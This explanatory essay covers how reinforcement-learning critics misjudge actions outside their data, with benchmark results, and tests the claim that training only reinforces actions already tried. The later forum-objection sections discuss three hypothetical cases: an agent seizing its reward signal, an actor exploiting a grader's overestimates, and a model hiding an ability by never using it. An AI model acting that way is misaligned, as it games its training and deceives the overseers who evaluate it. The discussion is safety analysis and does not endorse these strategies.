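The sum runs over all possible actions, and its logarithm behaves like a smooth maximum. Minimising this term lowers the highest values. The next term raises the values of actions stored in the data, which partly offsets the reduction for those actions.

Suppose three actions have values of 0, 0 and 2, and the data contains only the first two, equally often. The untried action has 79 percent of the total of exp(Q), so the penalty pushes its value down at a rate of 0.79α. Each tried action has about 11 percent of that total but makes up half the data, so the penalty pushes its value up at a rate of 0.39α. Minimizing the bootstrap error keeps the tried actions' values near their targets, but the untried action has no target, so its value keeps falling. In a neural network, the actions share weights,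 so updating one action's value can also change the others.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, the value CQL assigns to a policy does not exceed the policy's true value. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. The derivation assumes that every action appears in the data for each recorded state, because the formula divides by the action's frequency. It therefore does not directly cover untried actions, for which CQL depends on how the network generalises.

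The experiments used D4RL, a collection of offline datasets whose scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with soft actor-critic trained on the same fixed data:

| Dataset | Soft actor-critic | Imitation | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, random policy | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Cheetah, medium policy | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Walker, medium policy | 0.9 | 6.6 | 79.2 |
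| Hopper, medium policy | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

Soft actor-critic learns to control these robots well when it can try the actions it chooses. Offline, it scored near zero on most of the datasets from competent policies, even though imitating the expert's actions scored 109. It did much better on the cheetah's random data, probably because random torques cover more of the possible range. Data from a more skilful policy can therefore be worse for a method that follows its critic without constraint, because a skilful policy tries fewer different actions.

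### Adding an imitation term: TD3+BC

TD3+BC restrains the actor with the same kind of imitation term as DDPG+BC. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the actor maximises

λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with λ = 2.5 / average size of Q

where a is the stored action. If the critic's slope is constant and a state has one stored action, the actor settles at a distance of λ × slope / 2 from it. For values that average 150 in size, a slope of 3 moves the actor by only 0.025, on a scale from −1 to 1. A false slope of 60 would move it by 0.5, so the imitation term restrains the actor without setting a fixed limit.

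TD3+BC scored a total of 979 across 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 764 for CQL and 595 for imitation. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. The CQL total comes from a new run of its published code, which scored lower than the original paper reported. On the hopper's medium data, for instance, the new run scored 44 instead of 58.

Without the imitation term, TD3 performed poorly except on some of the random datasets, where the term hurts performance. TD3+BC scored 10 on the cheetah's random data, while soft actor-critic, which did not have to imitate random actions, had scored 30. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* also found that every offline method it tested produced policies with occasional very bad episodes, even when the average was good. Policies that TD3 had trained online were much more consistent. The paper suggests this is because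 an offline policy encounters unfamiliar states that it never had the chance to learn from.

### Never querying untried actions: implicit Q-learning

All three of these algorithms still evaluate some actions outside the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) removes them from the critic's training altogether. Its algorithm, IQL, appeared earlier as a source of critics for comparing AWR with DDPG+BC. It trains two networks, V(s) and Q(s,a), by minimising

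|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

and

( r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a) )²

Here 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, V is the average value of the stored actions. A higher τ moves V towards the value of the best one. If the data contains two equally common actions worth −160 and −140, the average is −150, but with τ at 0.9 V is −142. The next state's value then reflects a good recorded action, and the algorithm never has to estimate the value of an action outside the data.

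*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes how an IQL critic can train a policy through either AWR or a DDPG-style loss with an imitation term. The DDPG-style loss lets the actor extrapolate, but an overrated action still cannot raise the values of earlier states, because the critic's targets never include it. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues got such good results from following these critics to actions outside the data.

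### How the remedies compare in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use several of these algorithms as baselines. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library, includes IQL and TD3+BC. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compares its method with IQL, flow policies such as FQL, and ReBRAC, a tuned successor to TD3+BC. ReBRAC can apply an imitation penalty to the critic's targets as well as to the actor. It also uses larger networks, larger batches and layer normalisation, according to *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025). The actor's penalty seems to matter most. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) sets the critic's penalty to zero because it has little effect, and tunes only the actor's for each environment.

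The most extensive recent score table is in *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a rival method, ICQL. Averaging its scores over eight locomotion datasets gives:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 54 |
| TD3+BC | 66 |
| ReBRAC | 76 |
| IQL | 77 |
| CQL | 78 |
| ICQL | 85 |
| DMG, a method from 2024 | 90 |

The differences between ReBRAC, IQL and CQL are too small to rank them. Several CQL scores are also identical to those published in 2020, which later reruns failed to reach. Still, the table suggests that the original remedies perform worse than newer ones on these tasks.

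Rankings also depend on tuning. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used default settings throughout, on tasks where an agent must adapt to new conditions from a few examples. IQL was the most robust. CQL generally performed about as well as IQL and was clearly better in two environments, and TD3+BC usually performed worse than both.

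In real applications it can be hard to tell which policy is best without trying it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) compared three of the algorithms on warehouse data, using another learned value function to estimate each policy's value. CQL had the highest estimate, 23 percent above the existing policy, compared with about 10 percent for BCQ and TD3+BC. But CQL's average immediate reward fell by 114 percent, with individual training runs ranging from a fall of 226 percent to a rise of 17 percent, while BCQ's hardly changed. CQL might have been giving up immediate reward for a larger gain later, or the estimate might have been wrong, since a learned evaluator can be wrong about untried actions just as a critic can.

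### The same failure in online training

Extrapolation error can also affect online agents if they make many updates before collecting new data. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random transitions on a task where a simulated finger spins an object. They trained soft actor-critic on these for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before letting it act again. During this training, the critic's values rose far above any realistic return, even for the actions in the buffer. The more updates the agent had made, the worse it performed afterwards. It could usually recover, but unlearning the inflated values took a long time and many new trials.

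To test whether untried actions were responsible, Hussing and colleagues added an imitation term during the long training phase. The values diverged much less but still rose too high. The optimiser may explain part of the remaining overestimation. Hussing and colleagues suggest that a wrong value for an unseen action causes a large update, and that Adam's momentum then continues the updates in the same direction. Taking the minimum of two critics was not enough to prevent this.

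The experiment is an artificial extreme, but values also diverged in ordinary training at 32 updates per step. In five runs with a simulated running humanoid, the divergence occurred at unpredictable times, not just at the start. Scaling the critic's features to a fixed length stopped the divergence in the finger task. With this change, soft actor-critic also learned the difficult dog tasks at a single update per step, where the standard version made no progress. On hard enough tasks, trying actions at the usual rate may not be enough to limit the critic's errors.

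In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the critic's error at untried actions. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk, using a critic that took the minimum of two estimates and had a network design meant to prevent divergence. They held out five percent of the transitions from training. At regular intervals, they reset the simulator to the states in those transitions, executed the current policy's action, and compared the critic's value for that action with a target based on the actual outcome.

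With one update per step and the agent still collecting data, the critic's error was larger on the held-out transitions than on its training data, and larger still at the current policy's actions. The states came from real experience, so this further increase was due to the actions. Voelcker and colleagues also found that overestimation grew when they raised the number of updates per step from 1 to 8 and 16. New data kept the values from diverging irrecoverably, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

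These errors can persist even if the buffer covers both old and new behaviour well. Suppose an earlier policy often brought the rod to a certain position and applied a torque of 0.5 there, while the current policy would apply 1.8 but rarely visits that position. The buffer contains plenty of experience from both policies but no trial of 1.8 in that position. Every time the critic trains on an old transition leading there, its target includes an untested estimate of the value of applying 1.8.

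MAD-TD uses a learned model of the environment to generate the missing trials. In five percent of each minibatch, it replaces the stored action with the current policy's action, and the model predicts the reward and next state. This removed the additional error at the policy's actions and the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, performance improved or held steady as the number of updates increased, whereas it stagnated or fell without these predictions.

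Voelcker and colleagues then repeated the test with random actions in place of the policy's own. The critic was trained on just as much additional data, but performance fell almost to the level without any predicted transitions. The critic had therefore lacked evidence specifically about the actions its actor was choosing.

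## What remains of the claim that only tried actions are reinforced

The claim that training can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred combines several statements, and some of them survive the move from REINFORCE to DDPG better than others:

| Statement | REINFORCE, PPO | DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| An untried action cannot become more likely | False | False |
| Training never scores an untried action | True | False |
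| Training never responds to the real reward of an untried action | True | True |

The claim isn't literally true even of REINFORCE, because generalisation can make untried actions more likely, an exception Sourbut allows. DDPG does this directly rather than as a side effect, since its actor moves towards an untried action when the critic's estimates rise in that direction. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on an expert's data, the actor moved to actions the expert would not have taken, so trials of those actions could not have caused the move.

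The statement about real reward holds for both families. The task with three tried actions could have two versions, one where the reward drops to −1 for any action above 0.5 and one where it keeps rising. The data are identical, so with the same starting weights and random numbers, the actor takes the same steps in both versions and reaches 0.7 at the same update. The difference in reward can't affect training until the controller executes an action above 0.5.

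This argument covers any algorithm that learns about reward only from trials, including one that learns a model of its environment, but not one that already has the rules. A Go program that has the rules, for example, can work out that a sequence of moves wins even if nobody has ever played it.

In Wei Dai's story, training makes an agent more willing to pursue its reward signal before it has ever tried to. A critic could supply the lookahead that Pope said policy gradient lacks, but only as an estimate. If nobody has seen what seizing the reward signal earns, the critic can rate it highly only because it resembles behaviour that did earn reward.

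### Extreme strategies

Suppose a rescue robot has to force open a jammed door, and pushing harder has always worked better. A critic trained on those attempts may predict even higher returns for forces the robot has never tried, including one that would bring down the wall. A policy trained with REINFORCE would have to sample such a force by chance, or work up to it as slightly harder pushes succeeded. A policy that follows the critic could reach that force in a few hundred updates, without the robot trying any of the forces in between.

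If the collapse earns a high reward, perhaps because the person inside gets out, the result confirms the critic's estimate. Bootstrapping then raises the value of whatever led up to the push. The critic could have first rated the push highly by mistake, since its estimate only had to lead the policy to real reward. This weakens the reassurance about the burning building, which depended on similar strategies having worked before.

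If the collapse earns a low reward, the critic's estimate falls and the actor moves away from the action that caused it. In a simulator the collapse does no harm, but in a real building the correction comes after the wall has fallen. Online correction is therefore reassuring only about mistakes that would be tolerable, possibly more than once.

The actor's dependence on the local slope is more reassuring, because a low peak can stop it well short of an extreme action. Strategies with many steps are even harder to reach. Q(s,a) assumes that the current policy will choose all later actions, so a step that raises the return only if later behaviour also changes has no value by itself. Suppose the return is the product of two successive actions, a₁ × a₂, and the policy outputs zero for both. Changing either one alone leaves the return at zero, so even a perfect critic has zero slope at both steps.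 The same problem arises if a robot must fetch explosives and then set them off to blow up a building. The actor can sometimes overcome this obstacle. If both actions start at 0.1, each slope is 0.1, and increasing either action makes the other's slope steeper. A faulty critic might also overrate fetching the explosives.

Most of the evidence about untried actions comes from robots that choose forces or movements moment by moment. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method, VGF. It starts with imitated actions and moves them a fixed number of steps up the critic's slope. Using only existing data, VGF succeeded 70 percent of the time on tasks with two cubes, compared with 29 percent for FQL. On the largest maze for a four-legged robot, VGF succeeded 3 percent of the time, and the best of the seven methods reached only 26 percent. Xu and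 colleagues suggest that more expressive value functions could help with long tasks.

They also built a small two-dimensional problem whose data came only from regions of low reward, and fitted a reward model to it. The best of 20 imitated actions stayed in those regions. FQL followed the reward model to a place where its prediction was wrong, while VGF reached an area of high true reward. So a method that leaves the data may find either a real reward or an error, and which one can depend on how it uses the model's slope.

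### What the forum objections establish

One commenter on Turner's original essay doubted that gradient descent depends on existing behaviour as much as Turner suggested, since GPT-3 learned to process the meanings of words, which it did not do at the start of training. Turner answered that supervised learning, unlike reinforcement learning, provides exact gradients towards the desired output. A critic gradient falls between these cases because it is the exact derivative of a learned estimate that may be wrong.

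Turner also discussed methods with a critic, using DQN as the example, and wrote that a DQN agent "just isn't updating off of experiences it hasn't had". DQN does train only on experiences it has had, but an update on one experience also changes the estimated values of other actions. Because DQN executes whichever action has the highest estimate, a single update can take an untried action from almost never chosen to always chosen, without following the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

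Turner illustrated this with a reflective agent that earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry it reached in training. A maze now leads to a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it values, so it never enters the maze, and training never reinforces going there. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how the reward would affect its training should also predict the reward and pursue it. Turner replied that people avoid vices in the same way, by foreseeing that they would get hooked.

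Adding a critic would not necessarily defeat such an agent. If nobody has ever eaten the blueberry, the critic's training data doesn't include the reward of 100 either. The same limit applies in Redwood Research's scenario, where a model hides an ability by never using it. A critic might expose the ability if its data included good performances by people or other models, but it can't learn the value of that behaviour from the model's own refusals.

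Gray's objection applies even without a critic. Suppose one weight in a network controls how strongly predicted reward affects its choices in every situation. If relying on that prediction earns reward in familiar tasks, an ordinary REINFORCE update raises the weight, which also changes behaviour in situations the agent has never met. Turner objected that this assumes the network already contains such a weight and that the gradient favours it. An agent that licks every lollipop it sees already earns the reward through a simple habit, which leaves little gradient toward anything more elaborate. Gray called this a real reason but a much more contingent one, and expected that someone could design training to encourage caring about reward. The rule that only tried actions are reinforced does not settle this dispute, because the same successful action can strengthen different motives.

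### Actors that search for a grader's mistakes

In another essay from 2022, Turner and Garrett Baker argued against AI designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. An actor that optimizes only for high ratings will look for plans that fool the grader. They compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares only about what his mother would rate as hard work. As the second child becomes cleverer, he finds odd behaviour that she would mistakenly rate very highly. The more plans an actor considers, the more its choice favours plans that the grader has overrated. This is the optimizer's curse, and overestimation bias in a critic arises in the same way.

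DDPG resembles this design, but the essay is about what a trained agent is trying to do. When a reader asked why it used the word "grader" instead of "critic", Turner explained that using an evaluative model to provide gradients to an actor "seems non-doomed to me". A DDPG actor is a network that turns a state into a torque, and it need not represent the critic or have the goal of scoring well on it. It can still learn to exploit the critic's errors, because the training process searches for actions the critic rates highly. In methods such as OPEX, which shifts each action along the critic's slope before executing it, the deployed system also performs this search.

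Steve Byrnes replied that Turner's case applied to simple graders that never change and face a huge range of possible plans. The robot experiments give this some support, because actors generally did much worse when the critic got no new data about the actors' choices. Byrnes also thought that giving an agent the right values directly leads back to the same problem, since the agent's idea of a diamond might differ from its designer's, and the agent would then pursue its own version.

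Rohin Shah similarly argued that a fair argument has to compare the risks of both proposals, since one could produce an actor that tricks its evaluator and the other an agent with slightly wrong values. Shah also considered limiting an AI to plans much like those that people or AIs had already tried. Shah thought this would make the AI meaningfully safer in the medium term, but that people would eventually want novel plans too. In offline reinforcement learning, engineers make a small-scale choice between familiar and novel actions whenever they set the weight of the imitation term.

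A participant in the discussion suggested that choosing plans with probability proportional to an exponential of their value, as soft actor-critic does with actions, avoids searching for a grader's mistakes. Wei Dai doubted this, and soft actor-critic's poor results on offline data support that doubt.

Another participant compared human planning to guided diffusion, in which a model of plausible plans largely determines the result and a score adjusts it slightly. The guided flow policies of Zhou and colleagues have this structure, but even they produced actions outside the data when the guidance was strong.

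Another objection was historical. When Turner later criticised older arguments that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward, one commenter replied that researchers in the 1990s saw methods like REINFORCE as a first step towards agents that plan with a model of the world. The commenter pointed to AlphaZero, which plays board games by combining a network with a search through possible moves. Turner answered that this search relies mostly on learned evaluations of positions, so AlphaZero need not be optimising reward itself. The commenter countered that a long enough search reaches the actual ends of games and corrects those evaluations. Either way, AlphaZero's search can favour a winning move that nobody has played.

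Another commenter added that it was reasonable in the mid-2010s to expect future AI to search for actions that maximise a learned objective, because DQN and AlphaGo were among the most celebrated systems of the time. The commenter thought this expectation had turned out to be wrong, because nearly everyone trains leading language models with variants of policy gradient.

### Language models learn mainly from text they sample

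Sources from 2026 bear this out for the reinforcement learning stage. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes policy gradient methods as the most common kind of reinforcement learning for language models after pretraining. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes modern systems as using PPO's objective or a variant called GRPO, which has no learned critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by

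(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A correct answer that the model could have given but didn't has no effect. Pope's remark about the missing gradient fits this case almost perfectly.

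However, reinforcement learning is only one stage of training. The *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, first by imitation and then with GRPO. A single model then learns from all of them through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and an expert, acting as teacher, supplies probabilities for each next token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports a similar distillation stage for a smaller model. As *Proxy OPD* (2026) points out, a model trained directly with reinforcement learning has to do its own exploring, while distillation lets an expert explore separately. The student can therefore learn to write something that only the expert has tried.

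Distillation can make a token more likely even when the student didn't sample it. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), earlier systems often estimated the difference between student and teacher from sampled tokens, but DeepSeek-V4 computes it over the whole vocabulary to reduce noise. The effect on rare tokens is small. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.4. DeepSeek-V4's loss, the reverse KL divergence, weights each token by the student's probability, so the upward push on the rare token's logit (the number that softmax converts into a probability) is only about 0.0065. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities would give a push of about 0.4.

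### Why a critic's slope cannot pass through a token

Unlike a torque, a token can't be changed slightly. A small change in a language model's probabilities either leaves the sampled token the same or replaces it with a different one. *NeuroMAS* (2026), a paper on training groups of language models together, explains that it uses a score-function gradient for this reason, because the reward can't be differentiated through sampled text.

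This prevents training from following the critic's slope, but a critic could still compare tokens it has not seen tried, as DQN compares moves in a game. The usual methods don't do this. PPO's value network supplies only a baseline, and GRPO has no value network. The literal claim that only tried actions are reinforced therefore holds up better for language models partly because of how developers choose to train them.

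Several methods avoid the obstacle by replacing tokens with something continuous. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the Gumbel-softmax technique, which replaces a sampled token with a weighted mixture of tokens, so that a small change in the probabilities changes the mixture slightly. The reward must then be differentiable too. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) also lets a model reason in mixtures of tokens, and each step updates the probabilities of several tokens. But it still scores sampled reasoning with a version of GRPO, so making tokens continuous is not enough to make a method follow a critic.

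VGF comes closer, because it represents a whole response as continuous numbers, moves them along the slope of a reward model trained on human preferences, and converts the result back into text. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting responses can fall outside the range the original model would plausibly produce. They tested VGF on models with 2.8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. VGF's summaries beat the reference summaries 68 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO and 58 percent for choosing the best of several samples. In a dialogue task, VGF's win rate was 59 percent, compared with 46 percent for PPO and 49 percent for choosing the best of several samples. These models are small by current standards, and the win rates don't show whether the better responses were ones the original model would rarely have written.

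Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, argue that PPO and GRPO already behave somewhat like methods that follow a value function's slope. For continuous actions with added noise, they use the same integration by parts that links the score-function gradient to the deterministic one. For text, they point out that a transformer's attention connects each position to earlier ones, so training can carry information backwards without passing through the sampled tokens. The part that is missing because of sampling is at most

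C × √( H / log|V| )

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and C depends on the network.

This does not give the update access to untried text. Its backward signal is a sum over the sampled tokens, each weighted by its score, so the signal is zero if every score in a group is zero. The bound is also tightest when entropy is low and the model rarely samples anything but its most likely token. The result may help explain how GRPO assigns credit within an answer, but it does not solve the problem of finding a new one.

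### Robots and flow policies

Robot movements are continuous, so developers can use a critic's slope even when the policy is a large network. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a short sequence of movements. Many of these models generate the movements with a flow policy on top of a pretrained vision-language network. The claim that only tried actions are reinforced may therefore be true of how one part of a robot's network learned but not another.

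Applying TD3's or soft actor-critic's update directly to such a model can fail because the gradient has to pass back through every step of the flow. If each of ten steps amplifies the gradient by a factor of 1.5, it grows almost 58-fold. *Q-VGM* (2026) reports that gradients exploded and training collapsed with this approach. Its method uses the critic's slope at the finished movement to set a target for each step, so no gradient has to pass through the whole sequence. In simulation, the method needed less new experience than PPO to fine-tune the model.

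*FlowDPG* (2026) adapts the deterministic policy gradient to flow policies for real robot arms. It shifts the movement the actor proposes along the critic's slope, with a normalised step length, and trains the actor to imitate the shifted movement. After initial training on existing data, the robot executes the actor's choices, and both networks learn from a mixture of demonstrations and new trials. The paper contrasts its method with those that discard the slope, such as AWR and RECAP. RECAP gives the policy an extra input indicating how good each recorded action was, and *DiffGR00T* (2026) describes it as a form of supervised learning from the robot's experience. Current work on large robot models thus includes both methods that follow a critic's slope and methods that learn from executed actions.

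A critic can also steer a model whose weights stay fixed. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) added a critic of about 2.7 million parameters to a model with 450 million. It trained the critic with IQL on recorded attempts and used the critic's slope to adjust movements as the model generated them. The overall success rate on six tasks with a physical robot rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) instead trains a small network to reproduce the critic's guidance, so the robot doesn't need to run the critic. This method improved several pretrained models in simulation and was the most reliable of those compared when every task had to use the same guidance strength.

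Seo and colleagues note that PPO had long been the standard choice for training walking robots in simulation, because it is easy to run across many simulations at once. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) says that off-policy methods have been surprisingly difficult to extend to thousands of parallel simulations, and proposes changes to soft actor-critic for this purpose. Soft actor-critic is also used to continue training on the robot itself. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) ran it on a race car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot that had already trained in simulation, so that real trials could correct errors the critic had learned from the simulator.
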